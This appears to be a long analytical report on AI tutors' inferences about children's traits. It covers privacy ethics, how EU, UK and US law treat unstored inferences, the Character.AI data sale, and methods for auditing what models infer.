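### Keeping the text

Companies' promises about storage often cover less than they seem to. A platform might delete every guess at the end of a session but keep the conversations for a year. Anyone with access to those conversations could then ask a model to guess again, which the Reddit study showed costs little.

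The new guess may be more accurate than the deleted one, because models improve and the platform collects more of the child's writing. It may also be about a different trait. A platform that has only inferred reading level could be sold to a company that wants to infer mental health, and the buyer could use last year's conversations to do it. A promise to delete guesses therefore adds little unless the platform also deletes the text.

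Philosophers disagree about whether merely holding a child's writing reduces the child's privacy. *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods* contrasts two examples about diaries. In Véliz's, a friend obtains someone's diary in case she ever feels like reading it, and this violates the owner's right to privacy even though the friend hasn't opened it. In Kevin Macnish's, a stranger finds a diary in a coffee shop and returns it unopened half an hour later, and the owner has lost no privacy. A platform that keeps children's conversations for no particular purpose looks more like the friend. One that keeps them for 30 days to investigate safeguarding reports, and then deletes them, has a better excuse than the friend.

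Acting on a guess can also affect a child after every record of the guess is gone. If a tutor sets easy work for a term because of a guess, the child misses a term of harder work, and deleting the guess afterward won't make up for that. The next system to read the child's answers to the easy work could also take them as evidence that the child was weak all along. If the platform keeps the tutor's replies, someone could even infer the original guess from how simple the explanations are.

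Deleting a guess about a child can make things worse if the child was treated badly because of it. Without a record, a parent who wonders why the lessons became so easy has nothing to inspect, and the company may not know the answer either. Storing the guess creates a risk of leaks and reuse, but the record may also be the only evidence that something went wrong. A brief log of decisions that changed a child's lessons, open to the child's parents and teachers, might protect the child better than no log, as long as it doesn't become a permanent file of suspected disabilities.

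If the platform also deletes the text, and the guess never affected anything, regenerating the guess is no longer a concern. The remaining question is whether the company should have been looking for that trait at all.

### What childhood changes

Mainz's principle protects only inferences from legitimately obtained information, and that condition is hard to meet with children. Mainz argues that adults can sometimes waive a right unintentionally through what they communicate to others, and notes that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online. A ten-year-old may not know that writing "the words keep moving about" could suggest a diagnosis. If the teacher set the homework, the child also wasn't free to refuse it.

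Mainz also makes an exception for deception. If Tom had asked Smith about dialysis to learn about his kidneys, knowing that Smith wouldn't see the connection and would object if he did, Tom might have obtained the information illegitimately. A tutor that asks a child a friendly question about their evening to work out what their home life is like would be doing much the same.

Parents can consent for a child, but only to what they understand. A mother who agrees to let the tutor help her son with fractions hasn't obviously agreed to let it guess his state of mind. Children also reveal things about their parents. A child who writes "Mum is on nights" gives the tutor information about a woman who has typed nothing and may not know that it exists. Mainz thinks that such inferences about third parties violate no rights, because people constantly learn about each other through friends and relatives.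 They do, but a mother can usually guess what her neighbours know about her, which is harder with a tutor she may not know about.

Children are also still learning to manage what they reveal. The philosopher Andrei Marmor bases the right to privacy on people's interest in reasonable control over how they present themselves, including the ability to show different sides of themselves to different people. A child who tells their nan about a nightmare but tells the tutor only about the dragon is practising this. If adults always seem to know what the child left out, the child has less opportunity to learn this control.

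Menges (2024) argues in *The right to privacy and the deep self* that people have a right that others not make personal information about them flow unless the flow expresses their "deep self", meaning who they fundamentally are, and doesn't conflict with it. This is difficult to apply to a ten-year-old, because much of that self is still forming. It seems more reasonable to be cautious about flows that the child can't yet endorse or reject than to conclude that children have a weaker right.

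Parents need to know some things about their children that would be nobody else's business, and a tutor that noticed a possible reading difficulty and told no adult could leave the child without help. But a parent can also be the one person a child wants to keep something from. Rumbold and Wilson point out that it can be worse for a loved one to learn a secret than for strangers to learn it. Automatically sending a summary to both parents doesn't account for this. For example, a fourteen-year-old might happily tell half the class that they want to live with their dad but dread their mum finding out.

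Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, argued in a 1980 essay that children have a "right to an open future". Only adults can exercise some rights, such as choosing a career or a religion, but someone can violate those rights during a person's childhood by closing off the options. In one of Feinberg's examples, cutting off the legs of a baby who can't yet walk violates the baby's future right to walk down the street.

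No single guess by a tutor does anything comparable. But a tutor that classifies a nine-year-old as not academic, and sets work to match for several years, could leave the child at fourteen without the mathematics needed for a course they would have liked. Labels can do this partly through expectations. A teacher who sees "low ability" on a dashboard may stop asking the child difficult questions, believing this is kind, and the child may conclude that difficult questions are for other people.

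Feinberg's right to an open future can also count in favour of inference. A child whose dyslexia goes unnoticed may spend years believing they are stupid, which also closes off options. A tutor can offer help without deciding that the child is dyslexic, for example by saying, "Lots of people find these words hard. Would you like to hear them read aloud?" If the child declines, or accepts and then asks for something harder, the tutor can adjust.

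## How the law treats inferences that are not stored

European data protection law applies to processing information about a person. The main American law on children's online privacy applies to collecting it, and the main American law on pupils' records applies to records that a school maintains. An AI tutor that guesses a child is dyslexic but doesn't store the guess has processed information about the child. It may not have collected anything beyond what the child typed, and it hasn't maintained a record of the guess.

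### Processing under the GDPR

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Processing means doing almost anything with that data, and storage is only one of the listed examples, along with collection, use and erasure. The UK kept these definitions after Brexit in the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016).

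A guess about a child can be personal data even though the child never supplied it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam script were the trainee's personal data. The definition includes opinions and assessments, which would include a model's guess that a child is "probably dyslexic".

A platform whose tutor makes such a guess therefore needs a lawful basis and a specific purpose, may use only the data that purpose requires, and must tell families what it does. Not storing the guess satisfies the GDPR's limit on how long organisations keep data, but it doesn't satisfy any of these other duties. Parents also can't ask to see or correct the guess later if it isn't stored.

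No court seems to have decided whether a latent inference, which exists only in the model's internal activity, is information about the child. The platform has duties either way, because it is processing the child's text.

The company that runs the model may be in a different position if it never receives pupils' names. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that data without names can be personal data for an organisation that can restore the names, but not for a recipient with no reasonable way of identifying anyone. The company's case for relying on this ruling would be weaker if the messages included details that could together help identify a pupil, such as a tram line, a café and a mother who works nights.

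### Health and other special categories

The GDPR has stricter rules for "special categories" of data, such as health, ethnic origin and religion, which an organisation can process only with explicit consent or under another listed exception. A guess about a disability or a mental illness falls into these categories. A guess about age, location or family income does not, and a guess about first language does only if it reveals ethnic origin. Sears and Zard (2023) point out that the GDPR doesn't expressly include data about emotions, so a guess that a child is sad today may have less protection than a guess that the child is depressed.

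The leading case on inferring special-category data is the CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). Lithuania required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published declarations online, including the names of partners. A partner's name isn't special-category data in itself, but the Court ruled that publishing it counted as processing such data because a reader can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. The law firm Wiggin explains that the Court considered whether data "concerning" health or sexual orientation needed a more direct link to those traits, and decided that requiring one would be inconsistent with the rest of the GDPR.

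Taken literally, the ruling could turn much of what a child types into health data, because a sentence like "the words keep moving about" might reveal a disability. But a partner's name reveals sexual orientation almost with certainty, whereas most children who type "becuase" aren't dyslexic, and the Court hasn't said how probable a deduction has to be. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it ruled that the information revealed doesn't have to be correct and that the company doesn't have to be seeking it. In 2024 it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though customers might have been buying for someone else. A tutor's accidental or mistaken guess could therefore count as health data.

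UK courts don't have to follow those three rulings, which came after Brexit. In its guidance, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considers how certain an inference is and whether the organisation makes it on purpose. UK law lets organisations process special-category data without consent in some cases where they need to protect a child from harm. That exception could cover a guess about abuse, but not one about dyslexia.

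### Profiling and the UK Children's Code

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, for example by predicting their health, economic situation, behaviour or location. This definition closely fits trait inference, and it applies whether or not the result is stored. The GDPR's recitals, which explain the law but don't create rules, single out profiling as an area where children need specific protection. Another recital states that solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects "should not concern a child". Giving a child one easier worksheet probably has no such effect, but placing them in a lower set for a year might. The UK has since loosened its rules on automated decisions, though less so for decisions based on special-category data.

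The Children's Code, which the ICO issued in 2020, applies to online services that children are likely to use, although a tutor that handles data only on a school's instructions may fall outside it. The ICO's *At a glance* confirms that the code covers "inferred data", meaning information that a service works out about a child from other information or from the child's behaviour. Breaking the code isn't automatically illegal, but the ICO and the courts must take the code into account.

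According to the ICO's *Profiling*, services should switch profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to, taking account of the child's best interests. They don't have to offer a setting for profiling that is essential to the service the child asked for, or that they need for safeguarding. The ICO wants companies to interpret "essential" narrowly, and considers "providing a personalised service" too vague to be a purpose. A tutoring service could probably argue that choosing the next question based on the child's last three answers is essential, but it would be much harder to argue that estimating the family's income is.

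Dyslexia is a closer call, because the ICO accepts that a service might leave profiling on to make itself accessible to a disabled child, for example by identifying an ongoing need for subtitles or signing. A company could argue that giving shorter sentences to a child who seems dyslexic is similar. However, most of these guesses may be wrong, and a service that profiles children also has to protect them from any harm this causes. When a child switches profiling on, the service should explain in suitable language what will happen to their data, so a tutor that followed this advice couldn't start setting easier work without telling the child.

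Since 5 February 2026, the UK GDPR has required online services that children are likely to use to consider "children's higher protection matters" when designing their systems, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*.

### Emotions and education under the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school that uses such a system breaks the ban even if no one stores the results.

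The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. But *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limits the ban to inferences from such data, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition does. On this reading, an AI tutor may infer that a child is anxious from the words "I dint sleep much", but not from the rhythm of the child's typing. The Commission's example of permitted text analysis is a system that judges the tone of an article, not a ten-year-old's mood. However, the guidelines exclude all inferences made without biometric data from the ban.

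The Commission is strict about systems that use biometric data. People may choose to learn a language at home with an app that reads their emotions, but a school may not require pupils to use it. A system that detects depression in pupils doesn't qualify for the medical exception. Tiredness isn't an emotion under the Act, so a system may detect it.

The ban doesn't cover a guess about dyslexia, even one based on typing rhythm, because dyslexia isn't an emotion. The Act separately bans using biometric data to infer certain traits, such as race, religion and sexual orientation, but disability and first language aren't on that list.

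The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies two further points as unclear. The first is whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, as a tutoring system might. The second is whether biometric data must be able to identify someone, as it must under the GDPR. If so, many systems that analyse typing would fall outside the ban. The guidelines can't settle these questions because they are non-binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

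The Act also classes some educational AI as high-risk, including systems that evaluate learning outcomes in schools and use them to steer a pupil's learning, as many AI tutors do. A company can normally avoid this classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. An AI tutor that infers traits could therefore lose this exemption.

Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, arrange human oversight and build in automatic logs, so a tutor in this category will leave some record, though the log doesn't have to list every guess about a child. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

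### Collecting information under COPPA

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, generally requires commercial online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at these children and to services whose operators know that such children use them. It generally doesn't apply to non-profits such as Khan Academy.

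The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, defines collection as gathering personal information from a child by any means. Personal information includes any information about the child or the child's parents that a service gets from the child online and combines with an identifier, such as a username. If a child types "mum is on nights" while logged in to an online tutor, the company running it has collected personal information about the mother.

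A language model's guess about a child comes from the model, not from the child. When the FTC proposed changes to its COPPA rule in 2024, it declined to add inferred data to the definition of personal information, reasoning that Congress wrote COPPA to cover information collected from a child. It added that an inference could still count as personal information if a company combined it with information the rule already covers. A note such as "struggles with reading" in a pupil's profile might therefore count. A guess that isn't stored after the reply probably doesn't, although the company has still collected the text it was based on.

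The FTC's 2025 amendments left this position unchanged. They added biometric identifiers to the definition, barred companies from keeping children's data indefinitely, and required separate parental consent for disclosures to third parties that aren't integral to the service. The FTC doesn't consider training AI integral. Most companies had to comply by 22 April 2026.

The amendments also let a service record a child's voice without consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request and deletes it immediately. The need for this exception strongly suggests that data counts as collected even if a company deletes it immediately. The FTC made no similar exception for the content of typed messages.

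### School records and state laws

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, or FERPA, gives parents the right to inspect their child's education records and limits who else may see them. Education records are materials that directly relate to a pupil and that a school, or someone acting for it, maintains. In 2002 the US Supreme Court decided that when pupils marked each other's work and called out the scores, the scores weren't education records at that point, because the school wasn't yet maintaining them. A guess that a tutor makes about a pupil but doesn't save is even further from being maintained than a score read aloud. If the tutor saves the guess in the pupil's profile on the school's behalf, however, FERPA probably covers it, and the parents can ask to see it.

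Another federal law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, may cover some guesses that FERPA does not. In programmes funded by the US Department of Education, schools need prior consent before requiring a pupil to submit to a "survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals psychological problems or family income. This requirement applies whether or not anyone keeps the answer. No court appears to have decided whether an AI tutor's guess counts as such an evaluation.

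Colorado has one of the few rules that directly address inferences kept only briefly. Its 2023 privacy regulations normally require consent for inferences about matters such as health or ethnic origin. A company can make these inferences about people over 13 without consent if it meets certain conditions. Among other things, the purpose must be obvious to a reasonable person, and the company must delete the inference and the data behind it within 24 hours. It must not share either with any other company, including one that processes data on its behalf, so a tutoring service that sends messages to another company's model would not qualify.

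California's privacy law counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it to create a profile of someone's characteristics, including their intelligence and abilities. The state's companion chatbot law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to give extra protections, such as regular reminders to take a break, to users they know are minors. A confident age prediction might give a company that knowledge and so trigger these duties. SB 243 doesn't restrict guesses about disability or family background.

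### What Character.AI's saved conversations exposed

Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its business up for sale. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed sale of private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026). The company had barred under-18s from open-ended chats a year earlier but still had their data.

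The sale included users' profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Those scores are stored inferences, but a buyer could have made new inferences from the chats, which covered self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The attorneys general objected that the terms didn't limit what the buyer could do with the data or require it to honour deletion requests.

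Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*. Its chatbot told users who asked that it was a "safe, confidential space", according to a Justice Department filing that Smalley (2026) describes in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The department's bankruptcy office called the privacy policy "ambiguous" and wanted an ombudsman to advise the court, which could restrict or block the sale of user data.

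On 2 December, Character.ai named a buyer that had bid more than $32 million for its platform. The company promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) not to transfer under-18s' accounts or the associated data. Adults' chat histories will go to the buyer so that those users can keep using the service. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

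The undertaking is an improvement, but it can protect only the children the company recognises as children. If a fourteen-year-old gave an adult's date of birth and the company's age model failed to detect this, their conversations would go to the buyer with the adults'. The company also didn't say whether it would delete the data it withholds from the buyer.

| Law | Trigger | Does it cover an unstored guess? |
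|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Processing information about an identifiable person | Yes, though the status of a latent inference is unsettled |
| GDPR special categories | Processing data that reveals health, ethnic origin or certain other traits | Yes for disability and mental illness, but the required level of certainty is unclear |
| UK Children's Code | Profiling by an online service that children are likely to use | Yes |
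| EU AI Act, emotion ban | Inferring emotions from biometric data in education | Yes if based on typing rhythm, no if based only on text |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Evaluating and steering pupils' learning in schools | Yes, as part of the system, from December 2027 |
| COPPA | Collecting personal information from a child under 13 | Probably not, but it covers the text behind the guess |
| FERPA | Maintaining a record about a pupil | No |
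| Colorado privacy rules | Inferring health, ethnic origin or certain other traits | Yes, with a narrow exception for over-13s if deleted within 24 hours |
| California SB 243 | Knowing that a chatbot user is a minor | Only a guess about age, if it amounts to knowledge |

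## How to measure what a tutoring system infers

Whether a law covers a tutoring system's guess about a child often depends on facts that only testing can establish, such as whether the system made the guess and whether the guess changed the lesson. If the platform doesn't store its guesses, an auditor has to run the system on known texts and see what it does. Five quantities are worth measuring, and they require different kinds of access.

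| Quantity | How to obtain it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can infer when asked | Ask it about a trait and compare its answers with the truth | The model |
| What a probe can read from its internal activity | Train a probe, then compare it with a classifier that sees only the words | The model's internals |
| How often the tutor mentions or implies a trait unasked | Read its replies in ordinary sessions | The tutor |
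| How much a reply or grade depends on one cue | Submit the same schoolwork twice with the cue altered | The tutor |
| How often the system runs an inference that nothing called for | Compare what the platform ran with what each message needed | The platform's prompts and logs |

A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. The model behind a tutoring system might correctly guess whether a child has dyslexia whenever someone asks, yet never mention or act on that guess while teaching fractions.

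### Asking the model

The wording of the question affects how often a model guesses. A prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) is a reasonable starting point. It asks for one attribute, a short reason, and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and tells the model to answer "Unknown" if the texts don't support an inference. It allows guesses from concrete indirect clues but not from stereotypes. Someone misusing a child's transcripts would have no reason to forbid such guesses, so an auditor should also try a version that requires a guess every time.

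The answers then need a baseline. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* asked Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to infer seven self-reported traits of adult users from 7,481 of their conversations with chatbots. The scores are a form of F1 that equals accuracy when each answer picks one option.

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4% | 58.9% |
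| Gender | 58.6% | 49.8% |
| Ethnicity | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| Religion | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| Marital status | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| Age | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Education | 33.0% | 59.7% |

Kimi beat the baseline on only two traits because it gave common answers, such as "male" and "native speaker", too often. It also refused to answer for 530 other conversations, mostly about controversial subjects. An auditor should report refusals as missing coverage, since children who write about difficult subjects may have the most sensitive traits.

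This measure estimates what someone could learn from a child's text with a particular model and prompt. A better prompt, a newer model or a year of messages might reveal more. The measure also doesn't show whether the tutor makes the same guess when nobody asks it to.

### An audit of 1,000 essays

Suppose an auditor asks a model which of 1,000 pupils have a disability, giving it one essay by each. The numbers are invented.

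| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not disabled | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 870 of the 1,000 pupils, so its accuracy is 87%. Answering "not disabled" for every pupil would be right 90% of the time. A company could wrongly cite that comparison as proof that its model can't infer disability.

The model finds 60 of the 100 disabled pupils, a recall of 60%. Of the 150 pupils it flags, 60 are disabled, a precision of 40%. Since 10% of all the pupils are disabled, a flagged child is four times as likely as the average pupil to be disabled, and more than eight times as likely as an unflagged child. A private school that wanted to avoid the cost of supporting disabled pupils could use those flags. A teacher who wanted to help the flagged children would find that six in ten didn't have a disability.

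Accuracy doesn't show this because it counts every pupil equally, and nine in ten aren't disabled. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of pupils classified correctly in each group, is more informative here. The model's balanced accuracy is 75% (the average of 60% and 90%), while always giving the same answer would score 50%.

Accuracy can also improve while the system becomes less useful for finding disabled pupils. Suppose the model gives each child a probability of being disabled, and the auditor compares it with the truth:

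| Probability the model gave | Pupils | Disabled pupils | Actual share disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 60% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 20% | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| 5% | 600 | 15 | 2.5% |

If the platform flags only the 50 pupils in the top row, accuracy rises to 91%, which beats the baseline. But recall falls to 30%, so the system misses 70 of the 100 disabled pupils.

The table also shows poor calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities don't match how often it is right. The model ranks the groups of pupils in the correct order but greatly overstates the chances. A teacher who saw "90%" on a dashboard would be too confident about that child. The auditor could use these results to correct the probabilities, but should then check them on different pupils.

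Now suppose the model may answer "uncertain", and does so for the 350 pupils in the middle two rows. Its coverage is 65%, and it is right about 615 of the other 650, an accuracy of almost 95%. But always answering "not disabled" for the same 650 would be right 93% of the time, and more than half of the disabled pupils are among the 350 it didn't answer for. A model can also have high coverage and still guess badly. GPT-4o guessed first language for nearly every essay and did worse than the baseline on most topics.

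An audit should publish the four counts in the first table, so that readers can calculate all of these rates, and should also report calibration and coverage. As with guesses about age, precision depends on the base rate. If only 2% of pupils were disabled and the model's error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 40% to about 11%.

The report should also break down the errors by group. Suppose 100 of the 900 pupils without a disability are learning English, and they receive 45 of the 90 false flags. The model wrongly flags 45% of them, but fewer than 6% of the other 800. The overall false-flag rate of 10% would hide this difference, and a school with many English learners would see a much higher rate.

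Even 1,000 essays leave a good deal of uncertainty. If 100 of the pupils are disabled, a measured recall of 60% is compatible with a true recall of roughly 50% to 69%. An audit with only 20 disabled pupils could hardly distinguish a good system from a mediocre one.

### Reading the model's internal activity

An auditor can look for latent inference by training a probe on the model's internal activity as it processes pupils' texts. The probe should be tested on pupils whose texts were not used to train it, or it may succeed by recognising a child's habits or favourite subjects. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* kept each participant's conversations in the same split for this reason.

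A good score can still come from the probe or the words in the writing rather than from what the model has learned. *How High Is 0.6?* notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can learn the task itself, and that even networks with random, untrained weights can support high probe scores. One control is to train the same simple probe on an untrained copy of the model. If the probe does just as well on the untrained copy, its score is not evidence of what the model has learned.

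The more important control is a classifier that reads only the words. *How High Is 0.6?* treats its score as a floor and measures how much of the remaining room for improvement the probe achieves:

Share of headroom = (probe score − text-only score) ÷ (best possible score − text-only score)

For gender in Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations, the probe scored 0.94 and the text-only classifier scored 0.92. If a perfect score is 1, the probe could have improved on the classifier by at most 0.08, and it achieved about a quarter of that. Because the possible improvement was so small, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in either score would change this share a great deal. For education, the share was negative because the probe scored slightly lower than the classifier. An auditor needs texts in which the trait isn't obvious from the wording, so that the probe has room to score higher than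 the classifier.

Testing a probe on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on also helps. *How High Is 0.6?* re-examined an experiment in which researchers trained probes to detect whether comparisons between numbers were true, then tested them on Spanish–English translations. The text-only classifier scored 0.49, about chance, while the probes scored 0.97. The probes had therefore learned something from the model's activity that carried over to the new task, which the classifier did not learn from the wording. A similar test for pupils' writing would train a probe on essays about school rules and test it on stories.

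A model may have inferred something about a child even if a probe scores low. For example, a simple probe of Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, was only 74% accurate at classifying each square as black, white or empty. It was 99% accurate when the categories were the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or empty. The model had the information, but in a different form from the one researchers first looked for. Similarly, a tutoring model might represent how much help a child needs with reading without representing the label "dyslexic".

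A high probe score doesn't mean that the tutor uses the information. Outside auditors usually can't train probes on a commercial tutor, or alter its internal activity to check whether it uses the information, because the company doesn't give them access to the model's internals.

### Mentions, hints and refusals

To measure expressed inference, an auditor collects ordinary tutoring sessions, removes those in which the child disclosed the trait, and counts how often the tutor states or implies that the child has it. Two people should read the replies without knowing which children have the trait. They should also read replies to children whose messages contain no relevant cues. An offer to read a passage aloud might seem to imply dyslexia, but it doesn't if the tutor makes the same offer to every child.

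Comparison with a control condition also matters in audits of other products. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) tested whether AI assistants built into web browsers profiled users' location, age, gender, wealth and interests. One assistant, Sider, showed signs of profiling all five in the search condition. It also showed signs of profiling age and interests in the control condition, so the results for those two are weaker evidence that it learned anything from the searches.

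Measuring rare events requires large samples. If a tutor never mentions an unstated disability in 1,000 replies, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that sends a million replies a day might mention one 3,000 times a day. Counting these mentions also misses a tutor that gives a child easier work without saying why.

Asking the tutor "Do you think I'm dyslexic?" is a poor substitute for this measure. Companies can train models to refuse such questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model has inferred the trait. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested direct questions with three small open-weight models and 14,000 template-based conversations. In some conversations, the user mentioned foods, hobbies or other things that people associate with a particular group. When the user then asked directly about their own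 age, gender, race or social class, the models named that group in at most 2% of answers.

The models' internal activity looked very different. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, a probe of Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Indirect questions also drew out guesses. When asked for a story about the user at a festival from "my culture", Llama described Korean street food and K-pop.

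Models can even leave out what a user has told them. When users had stated their age at the start of a conversation, Gemma mentioned no age group in about 56% of its answers to later indirect questions about age. An auditor who concluded from those answers that Gemma lacked the information could have been wrong.

The probes had weaknesses too. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained them on introductions in which users stated their group, so a reading of "Asian" means that the model's activity resembles its activity after a user says they are Asian. It doesn't mean that the model would treat the user differently. The groups included teenagers and children under 11, and the probes for Gemma and Llama tended to drift towards "child" even in neutral conversations. A strong "child" reading in a tutor might come from this drift, so neutral text is essential here too.

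### Changing one cue

An auditor can test whether a cue affects what a child receives by submitting the same work twice and changing only that cue. For example, two versions of a fractions answer could have identical mathematics, with "because" misspelled in only one. If the tutor sets easier questions after the misspelled version, the spelling has affected the lesson.

Models often give different replies to identical text, so the auditor must first measure how much they vary by chance. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) tested six models on 600 real pupils' essays. They swapped gendered words using a list of 192 pairs, asked for feedback on both versions, and measured the difference in meaning by converting the feedback into lists of numbers. To measure chance variation, they also resubmitted 300 unchanged essays and found negligible differences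 in the feedback.

Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback from all six models by a small but statistically significant amount, about 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations on one measure. Changing female words to male ones had no clear effect on that measure. When the prompt stated the pupil's gender instead, only three of the models responded differently.

This is good evidence that gendered words affect feedback, but weaker evidence that the models inferred the pupil's gender, because many of the words described other people. In one essay, a friend who wanted to be a cowboy became a girl who wanted to be a cowgirl, which gives little information about the writer. Feedback also tends to quote the essay, so the exchanged words can make two replies look more different than their advice is.

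A cue can also change the subject of the text. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Gemma recommended salaries after reading users' earlier conversations, and topic affected the recommendations far more than demographic group did. For pairs of users who had discussed the same topic, the recommendations differed by $1,494 on average if the users belonged to the same group and $1,508 if they didn't. For pairs who had discussed different topics, the figures were $1,678 and $1,681. Replacing the tram in a child's text with a pony might therefore change the tutor's reply because the subject changed, not because the tutor guessed the family's income. Auditors can check for this by making another change of similar size, such as replacing the tram with a bus.

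Arif, Borah and Mihalcea applied a similar method to age in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026). They wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, then made a second version of each that hinted that the speaker was a child. A judge model scored 13 models' replies from 1 to 5 for safety and suitability. The hints raised scores by 0.887 points on average, just over half the 1.667-point gain from stating the age range in the instructions.

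That suggests the models acted on an inferred age, but the hints also added detail to the questions. For example, "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?" became a question about praising a friend's funny-looking drawing. A model could give a warmer and more concrete answer to the second version without estimating anyone's age. The hints also raised the share of replies with factual errors from 3.4% to 7.6%.

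An audit of this kind needs many essays on several topics. Tan and colleagues found that the set of words that distinguished feedback to labelled pupils became fairly stable at about 300 essays. Across two essay topics, 63% to 72% of those words were the same for labels about learning needs, but only 24% to 38% were the same for labels about race and gender, so a result from one topic may not apply to another.

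Each version should also go into a new session. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing differently depending on the pupil's supposed background. The order of prompts within a conversation also affected the scores, so a model that sees both versions may compare them instead of judging each separately.

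A useless tutor can pass this test, because a marker that gave everyone ten out of ten would show no bias. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, the models gave most mathematics answers near-perfect marks, and those marks had almost no correlation with the human ones. Auditors therefore need to measure the quality of the teaching separately.

### Inferences that nothing called for

A platform can run an unnecessary inference about a child without the child ever seeing the result. For instance, it might have a second model estimate each pupil's mood whenever they submit a page of fractions. An auditor can detect this by sampling messages, having reviewers decide which inferences each message justified, and comparing their decisions with the platform's logs of the inferences it ran. The reviewers should decide before seeing the logs, or they may start to justify whatever the company did.

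The most useful figure is the false positive rate, which is the share of messages not needing an inference for which the system makes one anyway. Zhang and colleagues' published precision and recall imply a rate of about 19% for their age trigger, which decides when to estimate age. If 100 of 10,000 tutoring messages justified estimating age, a trigger with the same error rates would produce about 86 justified estimates and nearly 1,900 unjustified ones.

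Safety checks make it harder to count unjustified inferences. A school may want software to scan every message for signs of danger, including messages that turn out to be harmless. It would be unfair to count all those scans as unjustified, but the auditor should still check that the system looks only for danger and doesn't also estimate family income.

Logs don't show what the model infers while doing another task. An instruction such as "adapt to this learner's needs" can lead the model to guess about disability without being asked to, and the log would show only an ordinary tutoring reply. The auditor therefore also has to read the standing instructions and use the other measures to see what effect those instructions have.

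### Where the true answers come from

To score a guess about disability, someone has to know which children are disabled. A dataset that pairs children's writing with that information is a list of sensitive traits, and publishing it could expose the children to the harm the audit is meant to prevent. Staab and colleagues kept their labelled Reddit profiles private because of similar concerns about adults, so other researchers can't rerun their main test on the same data.

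*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public alternative called SynthPAI. GPT-4 generated profiles of 300 fictional people, each described by the eight attributes used in the Reddit study. Language models then wrote 7,823 comments as these people in 103 simulated Reddit discussions. GPT-4 labelled each comment with the attributes a reader could infer from it, and a person checked the labels.

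Forty volunteers who tried to tell SynthPAI comments from real ones were right 51.9% of the time. GPT-4 inferred 76% of the attributes in the dataset correctly, about ten percentage points below its score on real profiles, and the 18 models tested ranked in much the same order as they had on the real profiles. The dataset is therefore useful for comparing models without exposing anyone.

Yukhymenko and colleagues' dataset is less useful for estimating how often a model would be right about a stranger, for the same reason as the Reddit study. Of 2,400 possible labels, it keeps only the 1,110 that the human checker could infer and that matched the invented profile. Its personas are also adults.

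Stereotypes are a deeper problem. The researchers told the models to write comments that strongly reflected their profiles without stating the attributes. A model can do that only by using what it associates with such people. In a children's version built the same way, a model playing a dyslexic pupil would probably scatter spelling mistakes everywhere. Another model that took bad spelling to mean dyslexia would then score very well because of the error the test should detect. Synthetic comments look real to volunteers, but that doesn't show whether real dyslexic children write that way.

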